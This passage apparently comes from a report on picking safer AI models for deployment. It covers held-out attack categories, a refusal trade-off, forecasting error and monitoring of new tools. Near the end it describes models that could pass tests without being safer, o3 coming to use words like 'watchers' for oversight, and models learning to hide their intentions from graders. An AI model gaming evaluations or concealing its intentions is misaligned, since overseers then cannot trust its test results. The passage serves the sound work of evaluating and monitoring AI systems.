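| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0.0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

With all 44 models available, at least one was perfect on each new group of requests, but the model with the best record on the other groups failed 11.3% of the time. The record was still useful, since choosing in advance from 44 models gave half the harm of choosing from two. When the requests came from new categories, the chosen model was about 4 to 11 percentage points worse than the best in hindsight. The gap was only 0.3 to 3.0 points when the categories stayed the same, so most of the gap on new categories came from the change in attacks.

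Many comparisons don't show this loss. At least one major routing benchmark compares its router with the model that turns out best on the test data, which no developer could have picked beforehand. The router in the table does worse than the model that is best on the test data, but slightly better than the one chosen in advance. That advantage doesn't come mainly from matching models to requests. In 82% to 91% of the groups of models, the router sent every request to the model the simple rule had chosen.

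The loss varies a lot. With two models, it ranged from 1.3 to 11.8 points depending on which requests Bhatti and Vaddina held out. They then checked seven safety datasets, and only three passed their preregistered statistical test. On AgentDojo, the loss was seven to nine times larger with whole sets of tasks held out than with a random split.

Choosing only by harm can also favor a model that refuses more harmless requests. In a pool of 44 models, the one with the least harmful output refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. That model may be a poor choice for a product whose users mostly make harmless requests, even if it remains just as safe when conditions change.

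A developer can estimate how well a selection rule will work on unfamiliar attacks by leaving out one whole category of attack at a time, choosing a model using the rest, and scoring it on the missing category. The result will usually be worse than a random split of the same data suggests, but it is a more realistic estimate. It may still be too optimistic, because somebody already knew about every category in the data.

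### New tools and new training methods

All of these checks need examples of the new conditions, or at least similar ones. A developer may have neither when a candidate gains an affordance that no earlier model had, such as access to a new kind of account. Replaying more old conversations doesn't help, because they contain no opportunities to use the new affordance.

A new training method causes a different problem, because the relation between test scores and deployment rates may change. Suppose that a developer fits a line through *n* earlier models to convert scores into rates, and that the points scatter around the line with standard deviation *e*. For a new candidate with score x, the standard deviation of the forecast error is

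e × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²),

where x̄ is the earlier models' average score. With three earlier models that scored 1, 2 and 3, the error is about 1.2*e* for a candidate that scores 2, and 2.4*e* for one that scores 5. Three models also give a very poor estimate of *e* itself, so a 95% interval has to extend 12.7 of these standard deviations in each direction.

Even that interval assumes that the candidate follows the same line as the earlier models. If the new method makes the candidate better at passing tests but no safer, its score will be ordinary and its forecast misleadingly normal. The earlier models' results would not reveal this, however accurate the forecasts for those models were.

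New training can also make graders less accurate. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" increasingly referred to oversight during o3's training, which took extensive reading by hand to discover. A grader that had worked well on earlier models could easily have missed this change. Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less clearly or learn to hide their intentions, which would make deception harder to detect.

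The developer can limit early access to a new tool and watch it closely. If people check 300 representative uses and find no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If the tool accounts for 1% of all use, it would then add at most 10 failures per 100,000 responses overall. If it grows to 10% of all use, the developer would need 3,000 representative uses without a failure to keep the same limit. But early users are rarely representative, and they may use the tool more cautiously than later users.
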